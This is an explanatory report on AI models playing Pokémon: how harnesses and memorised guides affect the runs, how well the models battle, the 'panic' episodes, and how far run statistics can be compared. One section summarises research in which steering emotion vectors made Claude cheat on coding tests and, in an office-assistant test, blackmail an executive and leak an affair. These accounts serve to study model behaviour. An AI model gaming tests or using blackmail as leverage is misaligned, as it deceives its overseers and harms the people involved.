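Fable 5 won its first badge in Sapphire nearly 700 turns sooner than in FireRed. Hu puts this down mainly to two changes in the harness. According to *Further Optimizing the Vision-Only Harness*, the earlier instructions told the model what to record in its notes, such as its location, objective and team. The new ones let the model choose what to record, up to a limit of about 1,000 tokens. For Sapphire, Hu also removed the advice to press only one to five buttons at a time.

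Fable 5 averaged 4.26 button presses per turn in Sapphire, compared with 3.34 in FireRed. At those rates, it took roughly 4,700 presses to earn the first badge in Sapphire and 6,000 in FireRed. That gap is much smaller than the gap in turns, so a good part of the speedup came from making more presses per turn. The run shows that Fable 5's memory extends beyond Kanto, but it doesn't show that this memory made it faster.

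### A game without guides

Hu wanted a game that Fable 5 could not have memorised and chose Pokémon Team Rocket Edition, a ROM hack released in January 2026. The player is a recruit in the criminal gang and starts on Five Island, which FireRed players normally reach late in the game. The hack was originally a Spanish project, and Hu again used a Chinese translation.

After 2,000 turns of the hack, Fable 5 was in the middle of the first mission. Hu estimates that a person would need 40 to 60 minutes to get this far, and two and a half to three hours to match Fable 5's progress in FireRed. By these estimates, it got between a fifth and two fifths as far in the hack as in FireRed. Hu also gives a tenfold gap in the share of the story completed, but this is mostly because the hack is so long.

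| Measure | FireRed | ROM hack | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses of the word "blocked" in the model's text | 264 | 905 | 3.4 times as many |
| Records of repeated dialogue | 6 | 34 | 5.7 times as many |
| Output tokens | 513,000 | 921,000 | 80% more |
| Cost | $73.50 | $113.44 | 54% more |
| Share of repeated frames | 8% | 11% | Slightly higher |
| Updates to the notes | 68 | 66 | Almost none |

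Fable 5 had trouble remembering where it had been. At turn 456, it noted that a building with a red roof and a Poké Ball sign looked like a Pokémon Center, then walked on. At turn 1,570, it got an errand involving a chef at the island's Pokémon Center. Instead of going back to the building, it returned to the gang's base, and at turn 1,968 it was still guessing in its notes where the Pokémon Center might be. In Kanto, a model that forgets to write down where a town is can often recall the location from its training. Part of what looks like good note-keeping in the famous games may therefore be knowledge of the map.

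Hu's figures do not measure the effect of memorised guides very precisely. Hu acknowledges that the hack's warehouse maze is much harder than FireRed's first town, which could explain some of the slower progress. The harness has no access to the game's memory, so it can't count how often the character walked into something. Counting the word "blocked" in the model's output is a rough substitute, and a model that writes more will use the word more often. Per output token, Fable 5 used the word about 1.9 times as often in the hack as in FireRed.

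Some of the extra writing may have come from the harness. Hu describes the harness as unchanged but doesn't specify which version of the notes instructions the hack run used, and that run seems to have come after Sapphire. Fable 5 produced 34% more output in Sapphire than in FireRed. If the hack run also used Sapphire's newer instructions, Sapphire is the fairer comparison, and the hack's increase in output is about 34% over Sapphire rather than 80% over FireRed.

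All four games were in Chinese, so the language can't by itself explain why Fable 5 did worse in the hack than in FireRed. But it may still have made the hack harder. A model that can read only part of a town's name in FireRed can guess the rest from memory, but it can't do that for the hack's new characters and buildings.

The hack was also partly familiar. It keeps FireRed's menus, battles and some of its maps, and Fable 5 remembered that the original warehouse had doors with passwords. Fable 5 also learned a fair amount during the run. After losing to another recruit, it wrote a plan for a rematch, trained its Pokémon and won. So Fable 5 could play without a guide, but slowly. Remembered guides probably save it a lot of time in the official games, but a factor of three is only a rough guess because there was just one run of each game.

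### Why telling the model to forget doesn't work

Hu instructed the model playing FireRed to trust only the current screenshot and its own notes. Hu also wrote in capital letters that it should not rely on what it had memorised about Pokémon, but Fable 5 still named the parcel.

A model uses the same parameters to read the screen and predict what comes next as it does to store what it learned about Pokémon in training, so it cannot set that knowledge aside. When the screen shows three Poké Balls on Professor Oak's table, the process that identifies them also brings up the rival's choice. If an instruction could switch off everything the model had learned from games, the model would no longer recognise a text box as dialogue or a shrinking bar as lost health.

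An instruction can still change how a model uses what it remembers. Fable 5 mostly treated its memories as predictions and waited to confirm them on the screen, which arguably obeys the rule. Zhang's instruction to play as if new to the game seems to have helped Gemini avoid some false goals. Hu reports that in a second run, Kimi K3 marked what it remembered from guides with the reminder "trust screen over memory".

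Hu's rule also had a loophole. Fable 5 was supposed to trust its notes, but it could write anything in them. Once it had written "Oak's Parcel" there from memory at turn 78, it could use that knowledge without breaking the rule.

Developers have not agreed on whether models should ignore what they learned about the game in training. Liu reports that Anthropic's early instructions warned Claude against trusting its own knowledge. Zhang's critic model, however, gave advice from memory. *Open Source LLM Pokémon Scaffold* describes a critic that ranks information by how much to trust it, and seems to rank knowledge from training above the model's own map labels and vision. Relying on that knowledge may well be the best way for a model with very poor vision to finish the game, but it makes the result harder to interpret.

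### What a cleaner test would need

Hu plans to run FireRed with its geography rearranged, so that the graphics and rules stay the same but memorised routes no longer work. No results from such a run seem to be public yet.

Testing on the rearranged map would remove several of the differences between FireRed and the hack, but memories of the original map could mislead the player. A player who remembers that Viridian City lies to the north will go the wrong way first, and so may take longer to find it than a player who has never heard of it. If Fable 5 did badly, it could be because its memories no longer helped or because they misled it. Another version with new place names and a new story would help to separate these two causes.

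The rearranged map also has to be as difficult as the original. Swapping east and west is one option, since it would keep every corridor the same length. But most of the early route runs north, so the swap would change little before Pewter City, and the test would have to continue at least to Mt. Moon.

A developer could also avoid comparing different maps by writing a guide to the opening of the ROM hack and running Fable 5 with and without it. If the guide tripled the model's speed, that would strongly support Hu's estimate. If it made little difference, the maze or poor vision was probably the main obstacle. A guide in the prompt is not quite the same as one learned in training, but the test would show how much the information helps.

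Any of these tests would need several runs in each condition, with the same harness and language. The software should also record the character's position and collisions without showing them to the model. This record would replace the count of the word "blocked". At Hu's prices, five runs of 2,000 turns in each of two conditions would cost roughly $1,000.

### Did any laboratory train on Pokémon specifically?

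There is no public evidence that Anthropic, Google or OpenAI trained its general models specifically to play Pokémon. It would be surprising, though, if any of the companies had removed every Pokémon guide from its general training data.

Hu sees a possible motive at Anthropic, since Claude's stream has been a public showcase for the company since early 2025. Fable 5's knowledge is also very precise. It knew which patch of grass makes Professor Oak appear, whereas a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model playing FireRed named starter Pokémon from two different later regions. But Hu points out that Fable 5 is far larger, and larger models generally remember more.

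One viewer also suspected that Anthropic had trained Opus 4.5 on more pictures of Pokémon, because it could recognise the gym leader Erika by sight. General image training could also explain this. After the Fable 5 announcement, Karten (2026) wrote in *Training VLMs to use vision-only inputs to play games* that such training was "not just limited to Anthropic" and that his team had already done it with a small Qwen model. Karten assumes that Anthropic trained Fable 5 to play games, but offers no proof. Even if he is right, the games may not have included Pokémon.

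3DTested's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are competing to see whose AI can play*, a second-hand account of the Wall Street Journal's reporting, claims that labs have stepped in to tweak the models on the streams. A tweak could be almost any change. Mint's copy of the Journal article reports that the labs supported the developers.

Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *AI can’t beat Pokémon*, which reposts part of an Ars Technica article, reports that Hershey started the early Claude runs with a general model that nobody had trained or tuned for Pokémon. He said the model knew about the game from what it had read. Hershey works for Anthropic, and his statement dates from the time of 3.7 Sonnet, so it can't settle the question for Opus 4.7 or Fable 5.

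Claude's slow progress also makes special training unlikely, at least before 2026. If Anthropic had badly wanted a win, giving Claude a stored map would have taken much less work than training it. A model that had practised on Pokémon Red would also probably have learned to pick up items and recognise the switches in Victory Road. Outside the Pokémon Mansion, failing to do these two things held up Opus 4.5 and 4.6 the longest.

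Hu proposes giving several models the same quiz on obscure details of FireRed, such as which Pokémon the boy in shorts uses first. If Fable 5 scored far above GPT and Gemini models of similar ability, that would be a reason to look further, but it wouldn't prove special training, because one company may have collected more guides than another. A high score would also be weak evidence that a model had practised playing, since it could have learned every answer from text. The laboratories could provide better evidence by disclosing whether their training included Pokémon games.

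## How well do the models battle and manage a team?

The models spent far less time on battles than on mazes and puzzles, but they did lose some battles, mostly to the Elite Four and the Champion. They often won by relying on one very strong Pokémon.

### What a battle asks of the player

In each turn of a battle, the player uses a move, switches to another Pokémon, uses an item or, against a wild Pokémon, tries to run. Switching or using an item takes up the turn, so the opponent gets a free attack. Between battles, the player decides which Pokémon to train and when to walk back to a Pokémon Center. Returning too late risks having the whole party faint, but returning early wastes steps, especially for a model that navigates poorly.

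Liu and colleagues measured how much some of these choices matter when they tested the battle part of PokéAI. Each trial started in Mt. Moon with a level 15 Charmander, a level 15 Pidgey and five potions, and the model had to face 50 wild Pokémon. With the language model DeepSeek-V3, PokéAI won an average of 40.4 of the 50 battles over ten trials. The researchers then removed one option at a time.

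| Options available | Battles won |
|---|---|
| All | 80.8% |
| No running away | 79.6% |
| No switching, except after a Pokémon faints | 58.8% |
| No items | 32.6% |

Running away made almost no difference, partly because the model sometimes fled from fights it could have won. The potions mattered most.

An experienced human player beat 43 of a possible 50 wild Pokémon, or 86%, before both of the party's Pokémon fainted. So the test measures how long two Pokémon can last more than how well the model fights any one battle. The wild Pokémon averaged only about level 8, and almost any sensible attack would beat one of them. The gap between the model and the human is also too small to mean much, since only one human played and GPT-4o won all 50 battles in some trials.

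Some models got similar results with quite different styles. GPT-4o won 80.6% of its battles by attacking and rarely switching or fleeing, while DeepSeek-V3 often switched and fled. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which won 75.8%, usually switched once at the start to the Pokémon that suited the opponent and then stuck with it. The smallest model, Qwen-3B, did worse than random choices because it kept picking moves that do no damage or that it had already used up.

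### Why a high level can beat a bad match-up

Azure Heights Pokémon Laboratory's *Battle Damage*, a page on a fan site, gives the damage formula for the first generation of games, which players extracted from the game's code:

damage = ((2 × level ÷ 5 + 2) × attack × power ÷ defence ÷ 50 + 2) × same-type bonus × type × random ÷ 255

The formula uses the attacker's level and attack, the target's defence, and the move's power. For water, grass, fire, ice, electric and psychic moves, a single stat called Special serves as both attack and defence. The same-type bonus is 1.5 if the move has the same type as its user, and 1 otherwise. The type factor is 2 for a strong match-up and 0.5 for a weak one, and the factors multiply if the target has two types. The random number is between 217 and 255, so a hit does between about 85% and 100% of the maximum damage. The game works from the innermost bracket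 outwards and rounds down at each step.

In an invented example, a water Pokémon uses Surf, which has a power of 95, against a level 50 grass Pokémon with 150 hit points. This is a bad match-up both ways, because water does half damage to grass and grass does double damage to water. The opponent's grass move also has a power of 95. Suppose both Pokémon have two points of Special and Speed per level. If the water Pokémon is at level 80, the most damage it can do is:

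1. 2 × 80 ÷ 5 + 2 = 34
2. 34 × 160 × 95 ÷ 100 = 5,168
3. 5,168 ÷ 50 + 2 = 105, after rounding
4. 105 × 1.5 = 157, after rounding
5. 157 × 0.5 = 78, after rounding

The same calculation for three different levels gives:

| Level of the water Pokémon | 50 | 65 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its hit points (assumed) | 150 | 190 | 230 |
| Damage it does per hit | 27–32 | 45–53 | 66–78 |
| Hits it needs to win | 5 or 6 | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
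| Damage it takes per hit | 108–128 | 86–102 | 71–84 |
| Hits the opponent needs | 2 | 2 or 3 | 3 or 4 |

At level 80, the water Pokémon always wins unless a move misses or there is a critical hit, a random blow that does about double damage. It is faster, so it lands its third hit before the opponent does. At level 65 it usually loses, and at level 50 it has no chance. Levels help so much because a Pokémon's level is part of the damage formula and also raises its attack, defence, speed and hit points.

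Type still matters a lot. A level 50 fire Pokémon with an equally powerful fire move would do up to 128 damage to the same opponent, more than the level 80 water Pokémon does. But the player would have to train it first and send it out at the right moment.

The game displays health bars and short messages rather than the damage formula, and some of the messages are misleading. Azure Heights Pokémon Laboratory notes that the game may call a fighting move "not very effective" against Articuno, an ice and flying Pokémon, although the effects of the two types cancel out and the move does normal damage. Bulbapedia's *Damage* adds that the game reports a miss when resistances reduce the damage to zero. A model that copied these messages into its notes could record a false rule about types.

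### One Pokémon for everything

In Red, o3 and reportedly GPT-5 relied on one over-levelled Pokémon. Viewers also described Gemini as over-levelled in its first Blue run. Gemini had a smaller level advantage in its second run, but still had only one strong Pokémon.

A model can end up with an uneven team without planning to. If it always sends out its strongest Pokémon, that Pokémon gets even stronger and the rest of the party falls behind.

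The model makes up for poor tactics with more training, but people play this way too. *Twitch Plays*, a strategy document for a crowd playing Pokémon Blue, set out a plan to train Blastoise until it could beat the Elite Four. In *pokemon blue low turn low rng challenge run*, a player who wanted to use few turns and depend on luck as little as possible used the starter, also a Blastoise, in every major battle except the one against Lt. Surge, whose electric moves do double damage to it. The Blastoise finished at level 64.

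Relying on one very strong Pokémon also suits a language model. With a balanced team, the model has to keep track of the health, moves and types of six Pokémon. With one very strong Pokémon, in most battles it mainly has to choose a decent attack. The Pokémon's levels are stored in the game, so they remain even if compaction deletes the model's plan for a gym leader.

Relying on one strong Pokémon causes problems in long series of fights. The Twitch crowd's Blastoise, for example, ran out of uses of Surf. If the strong Pokémon faints, the rest of the team probably can't finish the fight. A model that understood this would make sure it could revive that Pokémon, but Gemini did not do this reliably.

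Relying on one Pokémon is sensible in an easy game, whether or not the models chose it deliberately. But winning this way is weak evidence that a model is good at tactics.

### The Elite Four

Because the party can't visit a Pokémon Center during the final five fights, the items in the bag matter more here than anywhere else.

One viewer reported that Gemini needed seven tries in its second Blue run, when it was less over-levelled than in the first. Several of its mistakes had little to do with choosing moves:

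- After losing, it spent many hours solving Victory Road again, although it could have flown straight to the Elite Four.
- It didn't buy proper healing items. It thought that a Full Heal restores health, but the item only cures conditions such as poison and sleep.
- It failed to use the revives in its bag on its only strong Pokémon, even after using them correctly before. It lost one attempt this way when the Champion was down to his last Pokémon.

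The viewer says Gemini could explain what a Full Heal does when asked, but did not consistently use that knowledge while playing. It's hard to say how many of the seven attempts better shopping would have saved, but the one Gemini lost to the Champion's last Pokémon was clearly winnable.

Claude Opus 4.7 needed only a few tries in Red, and viewers were surprised at how quickly it got through. After narrowly losing to the Champion, it bought revives as well as healing items, and it used a revive on its Ivysaur in the final battle. It responded to losing better than Gemini did, though Opus 4.7 is about a year newer and each model's record here comes from one run.

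The number of attempts is an imperfect measure of skill, because a party keeps the experience it gains in failed attempts, so repeated attempts make it stronger. This may partly explain why Gemini succeeded in Yellow Legacy after roughly 20 attempts.

### Battling against people

Pokémon Showdown is a free online simulator in which people battle each other with teams they built in advance. Players don't have to train their Pokémon first, so no one can win by having Pokémon 30 levels higher than the opponent's. Showdown ranks players on a ladder.

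*PokeLLMon* (2024) describes an early language-model player that won 48.57% of 105 ladder battles over two days in January 2024 and 56% of 50 battles against an invited player with over 15 years of experience. The paper's title calls this "human-parity". But ladders normally match players of similar strength, so a win rate near half is weak evidence of how strong the program was.

Karten, Nguyen and Jin (2025), in *PokéChamp*, combined a language model with minimax search, a standard method for two-player games. The program looks a few moves ahead and picks the action with the best outcome if the opponent replies as well as possible. It works like this:

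1. The language model suggests a few actions. A damage calculator adds its best attack, and a simple rule-based bot adds its best switch.
2. The language model predicts the opponent's likely replies.
3. A simulator works out the result of each combination, using statistics from past games to fill in what the player can't see about the opponent's team.
4. The language model scores the positions at the end of the search, and the program works back from these scores to choose an action.

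With GPT-4o, PokéChamp beat the strongest rule-based bot in 84% of battles. With a much smaller Llama model it won 56%, and the damage calculator playing alone won 44%. The choice of language model made a large difference, although some of these figures may rest on as few as 25 battles. The teams also mattered. When both sides had the same team and couldn't change a Pokémon's type during the battle, the Llama version won 83%.

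Against people on the ladder, PokéChamp ran out of time in about a third of its games and won 76% of the rest, or only about half of all its games. Karten and colleagues estimate that without the time-outs it would rank between the top 30% and the top 10% of players. That estimate is probably generous, because speed is part of the game and a faster version would have to search less. A faster version they tried in March 2025 had a lower rating. They attribute the drop to the model's outdated knowledge of popular strategies, but the reduced search could also explain it.

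PokéChamp's main weakness was predictability. In one battle, it kept using the same fighting move while its opponent switched back and forth between two Pokémon that resisted it. People who knew they were playing against the program learned to exploit this.

Both players in a Pokémon battle choose their actions at the same time, so a good player has to be hard to predict. Suppose one move does 60 damage if the opponent stays in and 20 if the opponent switches, and a second move does the reverse. An opponent who can predict the choice will always hold the damage to 20. A player who tosses a coin to choose between them does 40 on average, whatever the opponent does. The Elite Four don't study the player's habits, so a model can beat them without learning to vary its play.

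### Specialists against language models

The battling track of the PokéAgent Challenge tested different kinds of programs against each other. Karten and colleagues ran the competition in 2025 on a separate Showdown server, to avoid disturbing human players. It had two formats, one with first-generation rules and one with ninth-generation rules, which allow far more possible teams. The entrants played about 35,000 battles in two weeks of qualifying. The top eight in each format then played knockout matches, each of which went to the first program to win 50 battles.

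None of the top programs used language-model reasoning to choose its moves. Thirteen of the 16 places in the knockout stage went to teams that had built on agents the organisers had trained by reinforcement learning. One of these, PA-Agent, won the first-generation final 50–28. The ninth-generation winner, FoulPlay, used a search program and won its final 50–14. It can look ten or more turns ahead on promising lines. It also works out what the opponent is hiding, for example by using the damage from a hit to narrow down the opponent's stats, which a model with one over-levelled Pokémon never needs to do.

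The best agent the organisers trained has an estimated 82% chance of beating a randomly chosen human opponent on the ladder under first-generation rules, and 71% under ninth-generation rules. The organisers describe their strongest agents as competitive with top human players but not superhuman.

The time limits put language models at a disadvantage in the competition. Their programs often ran low on time and switched to a simpler method, or ran out and lost. The organisers have since added a leaderboard with almost unlimited thinking time, and they report that the trained agents are still far ahead. These results are from March 2026 at the latest, so they don't cover the newest models.

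Two papers seem to disagree about whether a generally capable model will also battle well. Liu and colleagues found that success against wild Pokémon mostly rose with a model's score on LLM Arena, a ranking of language models. In the PokéAgent Challenge, Karten and colleagues compared the battle ratings of 16 models with their scores on 49 standard tests, and called battling "nearly orthogonal" (almost unrelated) to those tests. That is too strong, because the rank correlations averaged 0.45 in size, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and the highest was 0.77. But some models that did very well on the standard tests battled very badly. The findings may differ because the battles were not equally difficult. Against a level 8 Zubat, a model mainly has to pick an attack that works and use its potions in time, while against a person it also has to guess what the other player is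 hiding and what they will do next.

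## What does talk of panic and homesickness in these runs amount to?

Stream viewers can read the reasoning a model writes at each step, and some of it sounds emotional. The best-known example is Gemini 2.5 Pro's "panic", which comes from a single paragraph in Google's *Gemini 2.5* report.

### What Google reported

Google's researchers write that some situations made Gemini simulate "panic" (their quotation marks). For example, when its party was low on health or on power points, which limit how often a Pokémon can use each move, Gemini repeatedly reasoned that it had to heal the party immediately or escape from the dungeon, for instance with the move Dig or an Escape Rope item.

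The researchers add that this state "appears to correlate" with visibly worse reasoning. Their one example is that Gemini completely forgot to use its pathfinder for stretches of play while the state lasted. It happened often enough that people in the Twitch chat noticed it at the time.

The link between Gemini's alarmed text and its worse reasoning comes from watching the stream, and nobody measured it. Google's report doesn't quote any of Gemini's text from these moments, count the episodes, or compare how often Gemini used the pathfinder during them and at other times. The report claims that low health causes the alarmed text, but only that the text and the worse reasoning tend to occur together.

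The same appendix describes a much calmer response to a real defeat. In a run with Charmander, a fire Pokémon, Gemini lost to Misty, the Cerulean City gym leader, who uses water Pokémon. It then spent more than 24 hours raising a Pikachu and a Bellsprout, both strong against water, by about 25 levels in total, and won the rematch. At other times, Gemini let its whole party faint in order to travel. The alarm seems to have depended on what was in the model's context at the time, rather than on a constant fear of fainting.

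### What the press added

Dexerto's *Google Gemini AI took over 800 hours to finish classic Pokemon game* said that AI can panic "just like humans" and that panic impaired Gemini's ability to reason. The second claim treats a loose correlation as a cause. NDTV's *Google's AI Chatbot Panics When Playing Video Game Meant For Children* compared Gemini to a person making poor, hasty decisions under stress, but Google's paragraph mentions only a forgotten tool, not hasty decisions. NDTV also noted that models don't experience emotions as people do.

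Google doesn't blame panic for any of the 813 hours Gemini's first run took, or say whether Gemini panicked less in the second run, which took half as long. The headline of PC Gamer's *Google AI happens to be really bad at playing Pokémon* makes it easy to assume that panic explains the run's length, because it mentions the panic together with the 800 hours Gemini needed.

### Going home, and Claude's outbursts

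After finishing Pokémon Blue, Gemini 3 Pro reportedly wrote that it wanted to return home and talk to the character's mother. Calling this homesickness assumes a feeling, when Gemini may have just been choosing an ending. The game begins in the character's house, where his mother is downstairs, and after the credits it puts the player back in the same town. Many stories about long journeys also end with the hero coming home. It's hard to say more without Gemini's exact words and the reasoning before them. Gemini had already won by then, so the message can't have made it play worse.

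Claude's stream has had outbursts too. Mint quotes one that begins "Wait! I see it now!" and then gives the coordinates of an opening in a wall. There is much less evidence of frustration or despair. The closest is a weakly sourced report that some early Claude models gave up and asked for a reset, but a model can do that without writing anything that sounds distressed.

### Does alarmed text go with worse play?

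Panic may well make Gemini use the pathfinder less when its party is weak, but there are also ordinary reasons why it might do so. If Gemini plans to leave a cave with Dig, it doesn't need a route. The party also tends to be weakest deep inside an unfamiliar cave, and the pathfinder could not plan through unexplored tiles.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose Gemini calls the pathfinder 10 times per 100 steps on explored ground and twice per 100 steps on mostly unexplored ground, whether its reasoning sounds alarmed or calm. If 80% of alarmed steps but only 20% of calm steps happen on mostly unexplored ground, Gemini would make 3.6 calls per 100 alarmed steps and 8.4 per 100 calm steps. It would use the pathfinder less than half as often when it "panics", even though the panic has no effect.

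Viewers are more likely to remember a lapse that comes with dramatic text than one that doesn't. To check whether alarmed text and lapses are linked, someone with the logs could compare steps with alarmed text to steps with calm text on the same floors, with similar amounts of map explored and similar context lengths. If the link held up, even if no one could explain it, a harness could look for alarmed text and remind the model of its tools.

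### Three explanations

The simplest explanation is that models imitate their training text, which includes people describing how they nearly lost a game. When the harness shows a party close to fainting, worried text is a likely continuation. The worry may then be only a matter of style and have no effect on what the model does.

Another possibility is a feedback loop. If Gemini writes that it must heal at once, the sentence stays in its recent history, so Gemini rereads it before the next step and may write another like it. After twenty steps, the history may contain twenty versions of that sentence and no mention of the pathfinder. If the next summary lists healing as an urgent goal, the loop can continue after compaction, much as a false belief does in context poisoning. Google's observation that Gemini repeated old actions when its history grew long makes this more plausible.

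A third explanation is that the model has an internal state that works like an emotion in some respects. Low health would activate a representation of something like panic, which would change both the text the model writes and the actions it chooses.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation in style only | Asking for neutral language removes the alarm, but play at low health stays the same | Play improves when only the wording changes |
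| Feedback loop | Deleting the alarmed sentences from the history brings the pathfinder back, even if the party is still weak | Deleting them makes no difference |
| State that works like an emotion | A pattern inside the network becomes stronger when the party is weak, and weakening it improves play | No such pattern exists, or weakening it changes only the wording |

### Emotion concepts inside Claude

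The best evidence for the third explanation comes from a different model and different tasks. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for representations of emotions inside Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate", without using the word. As the model processed each story, they recorded its activations, the numbers the network computes at each layer. They averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions. This gave them a vector for each emotion, which is a direction in the activations.

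The vectors respond to the meaning of a situation as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user said they felt great after taking a painkiller. Raising the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams made the vector for "terrified" stronger in the later layers, although little else in the message changed. Many Pokémon harnesses report health to the model as a number, so a low number might have a similar effect.

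The researchers then used a technique called steering, adding a vector to the model's activations while it worked. They gave it seven coding tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. The model could admit this or cheat, for example by writing code that worked only for the test cases. It cheated about 5% of the time when they strongly suppressed the "desperate" vector and about 70% of the time when they strongly increased it. Increasing the "calm" vector lowered the rate from about 65% to about 10%.

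The model's text did not reliably show what was happening inside it. In one example with "desperate" increased, the model cheated with no visible emotion in its reasoning. With "calm" suppressed, it wrote "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." before cheating. If Gemini works similarly, viewers who look for panicky text would miss some of the relevant moments.

Sofroniew and colleagues also found some of these vectors active during ordinary work, in situations that resemble being stuck in a game. The "panicked" vector was active when an on-screen interface was stuck or broken, or when the data seemed contradictory. The "desperate" vector became more active when the model noted that it had used 501,000 tokens and still had work to finish. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

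The steering results are strong evidence that such representations can change what a model does, but weaker evidence about the panic that Google described, because cheating on a test is different from reasoning badly. In the example with "desperate" increased, the model noticed that the numbers in most of the test lists were evenly spaced and used a formula to add them up, which was dishonest but took good reasoning. The closest result to impaired reasoning came from a test in which Claude, acting as an office assistant, could blackmail an executive over an affair. With "angry" strongly increased, it told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage. The researchers think the extreme anger disrupted its planning. None of the experiments tested whether a model forgets its tools.

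The results also suggest the three explanations overlap. The vectors respond to the emotions of any character, including people in stories, and the researchers think the model learned them mostly from human writing. If so, imitation would explain where the state comes from. The vectors also track the emotion that matters for the next few words rather than a lasting mood. For alarm to last many steps, the model would have to activate it again and again, perhaps by looking back at what it has already written, as in the feedback loop.

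### Why Gemini?

Google's models may be more prone to this sort of text. *Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026) tested several families of language models for expressions of distress and found emotional instability in Gemini and in Gemma, Google's family of open models, but not in the others.

In the same study, the base versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo, which had learned only to continue text, produced distressed text about equally often. Their developers' further training to follow instructions made Gemma's output much more distressed and the other two models' output less so. The distressed text therefore probably comes from human writing, but each company's later training affects how much of it appears.

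This fits the Pokémon record, where the only detailed account of panic is about a Google model. But Google published much more about its model's play than its competitors did, so similar episodes on the other streams may have gone unreported. All three researchers are also connected to Anthropic, which competes with Google. Outsiders can check the Gemma result, because Google lets anyone download that model.

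The distress was easy to remove. Soligo and colleagues trained Gemma on just 280 pairs of replies, with one reply in each pair marked as better, and the share of highly frustrated replies in their tests fell from 35% to 0.3%. The model's other abilities did not suffer. The researchers would still prefer developers to fix the problem earlier in training. Sofroniew and colleagues warn that training a model not to express negative emotions may teach it to hide them, while its internal representations of them stay active.

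### How to tell the explanations apart

The feedback loop is the easiest to test, using the same kind of saved-game comparison that would test context poisoning. A developer could start from a moment when the party is weak and the model's text is alarmed, and in half of the runs replace the alarmed sentences with neutral ones that give the same facts. If the model went back to using the pathfinder in the neutral runs, the alarmed text was part of the cause. The developer could also add alarmed sentences to the history of a healthy party and see whether the model stopped using the pathfinder.

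Looking for an internal state requires access to the network. Anthropic is well placed to do this, since Sonnet 4.5 has played Pokémon. Its researchers could measure how active the vectors are on the reasoning from that run, then start from a saved game and use the vectors to steer the model towards "calm" or "panicked". To see whether the vectors affect play, they could compare how often the model calls the navigator and how many steps it needs to reach the exit.

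Researchers outside the companies could have the original Gemma and the less distressed version play from the same saved game. If the calmer version played better, the distress probably affected the original's play, although the extra training may have changed both the distressed wording and whatever causes it. Gemma might also play too badly for any difference to show.

### Is anything felt?

The proposed tests can show whether alarmed text predicts worse play, but not whether the model feels anything. The feedback loop could make a model play badly without any feeling, and a being that felt panic might still play well.

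Google's researchers say only that Gemini simulated panic. Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" for patterns of behaviour like those of a person influenced by an emotion, and say this doesn't imply subjective experience. They note that a language model has no heartbeat or hormones, and that it uses the same vectors for its own character as for anyone else's. The vectors also don't last as human moods do, though the researchers leave open whether that matters. Luo Lab's *How emotions affect LLMs*, a commentary from a Stanford laboratory, calls it debatable whether such findings can teach us anything about emotion in biological brains.

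The commentary on the streams is especially weak evidence of feeling. A model that has learned from millions of people's accounts of being frightened or glad to be home can write similar sentences whether or not it feels anything.

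## Can step counts and completion times be compared across models?

Step counts and completion times mostly can't be compared across models, because the runs differ in game, in harness and in what people counted. A lower number in this table doesn't by itself mean that a model played better. Most of the step totals come from viewers. A blank cell means there is no reliable figure.

| Game | Model | Date | Aids | Steps | Hours | Outcome |
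|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, second public run | Early 2025 | Game-state text, marked tiles, short-range navigator, critic | About 61,000 to the third badge | | Three badges |
| Blue | Gemini 2.5 Pro, first run | March–May 2025 | Game-state text, stored map, pathfinder, boulder helper, critic; changed during the run | About 106,500 | 813 | Finished |
| Blue | Gemini 2.5 Pro, second run | From May 2025 | The same, but fixed | 36,801 | 406.5 | Finished |
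| Red | o3 | May–June 2025 | Game-state text, tile colours, minimap built by the model | 18,184 | Over 360 | Finished |
| Red | GPT-5 | August 2025 | Similar to o3's | 6,470 | About 168 | Finished |
| Yellow Legacy | Gemini, probably 2.5 Pro | August 2025 | Game-state text, tools built by the model | Over 160,000 | | Finished |
| Crystal | GPT-5 | After August 2025 | Verron's harness | 9,517 | 202 | Reportedly finished |
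| Crystal | Gemini 3 Pro | Late 2025 | Game-state text, tools built by the model | About 24,000 (weak source) | About 408 | 16 badges and the hidden boss |
| Red | Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025–February 2026 | Game-state text, marked tiles, improved navigator | About 230,000 | | Victory Road |
| Red | Claude Opus 4.6 | From February 2026 | Much the same as Opus 4.5 | About 30,000 to Victory Road | | Victory Road |
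| Blue | Gemini | About March 2026 | No ready-made map or pathfinder; the model could write scripts | | | Finished |
| Red | Claude Opus 4.7 | April–May 2026 | As before, plus zoom, stored screenshots and longer button sequences | Perhaps 112,000 (doubtful) | | Finished |
| FireRed | GPT-5.5 | 2026 | A lot of help | | About 51 | Finished |
| FireRed | Claude Fable 5 | By June 2026 | Vision-only | | | Finished, according to Anthropic |
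| FireRed | GPT-5.6 Sol | By July 2026 | Vision-only | | | Finished, according to OpenAI |
| Red | Jev, not a language model | September 2026 | A list of options, a guide, coaching by Claude Opus 5 | | Under 168 | Finished, according to its developer |

Among the finished games, GPT-5's run through Red has the fewest steps, and GPT-5.5's run through FireRed has the fewest hours. The two vision-only wins, in which the models had the least help, have neither a step count nor a completion time.

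Research papers sometimes get these figures wrong. *SpeedrunBench* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro finished in 406.5 hours "over two attempts", but that is the time for the second run alone, and the two runs together took almost 1,220 hours.

### What one step contains

A step can hold one button press or dozens. The limit depends on the harness, and developers change it.

Suppose a stretch of the game takes 60 button presses to walk and 20 presses of A to advance dialogue. If the harness allows five presses per step while walking but only one press of A per step, the model needs at least 12 + 20 = 32 steps. If the harness allows 20 presses of either kind per step, the minimum falls to four steps, one eighth as many, even though the model presses the same buttons.

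Hershey made this kind of change for Claude Opus 4.7, so one viewer suspects that the model used more presses than Opus 4.6 to make the same progress. Nobody seems to have published the press counts needed to check this. The same viewer pointed out that the higher limit would not necessarily have made older models faster, because they might have used it to make longer mistakes. If the first press of a sequence sends the character into a wall, the rest may be wasted. So step counts partly reflect how well a model plans several moves without checking the screen, but only when the models being compared have the same limit.

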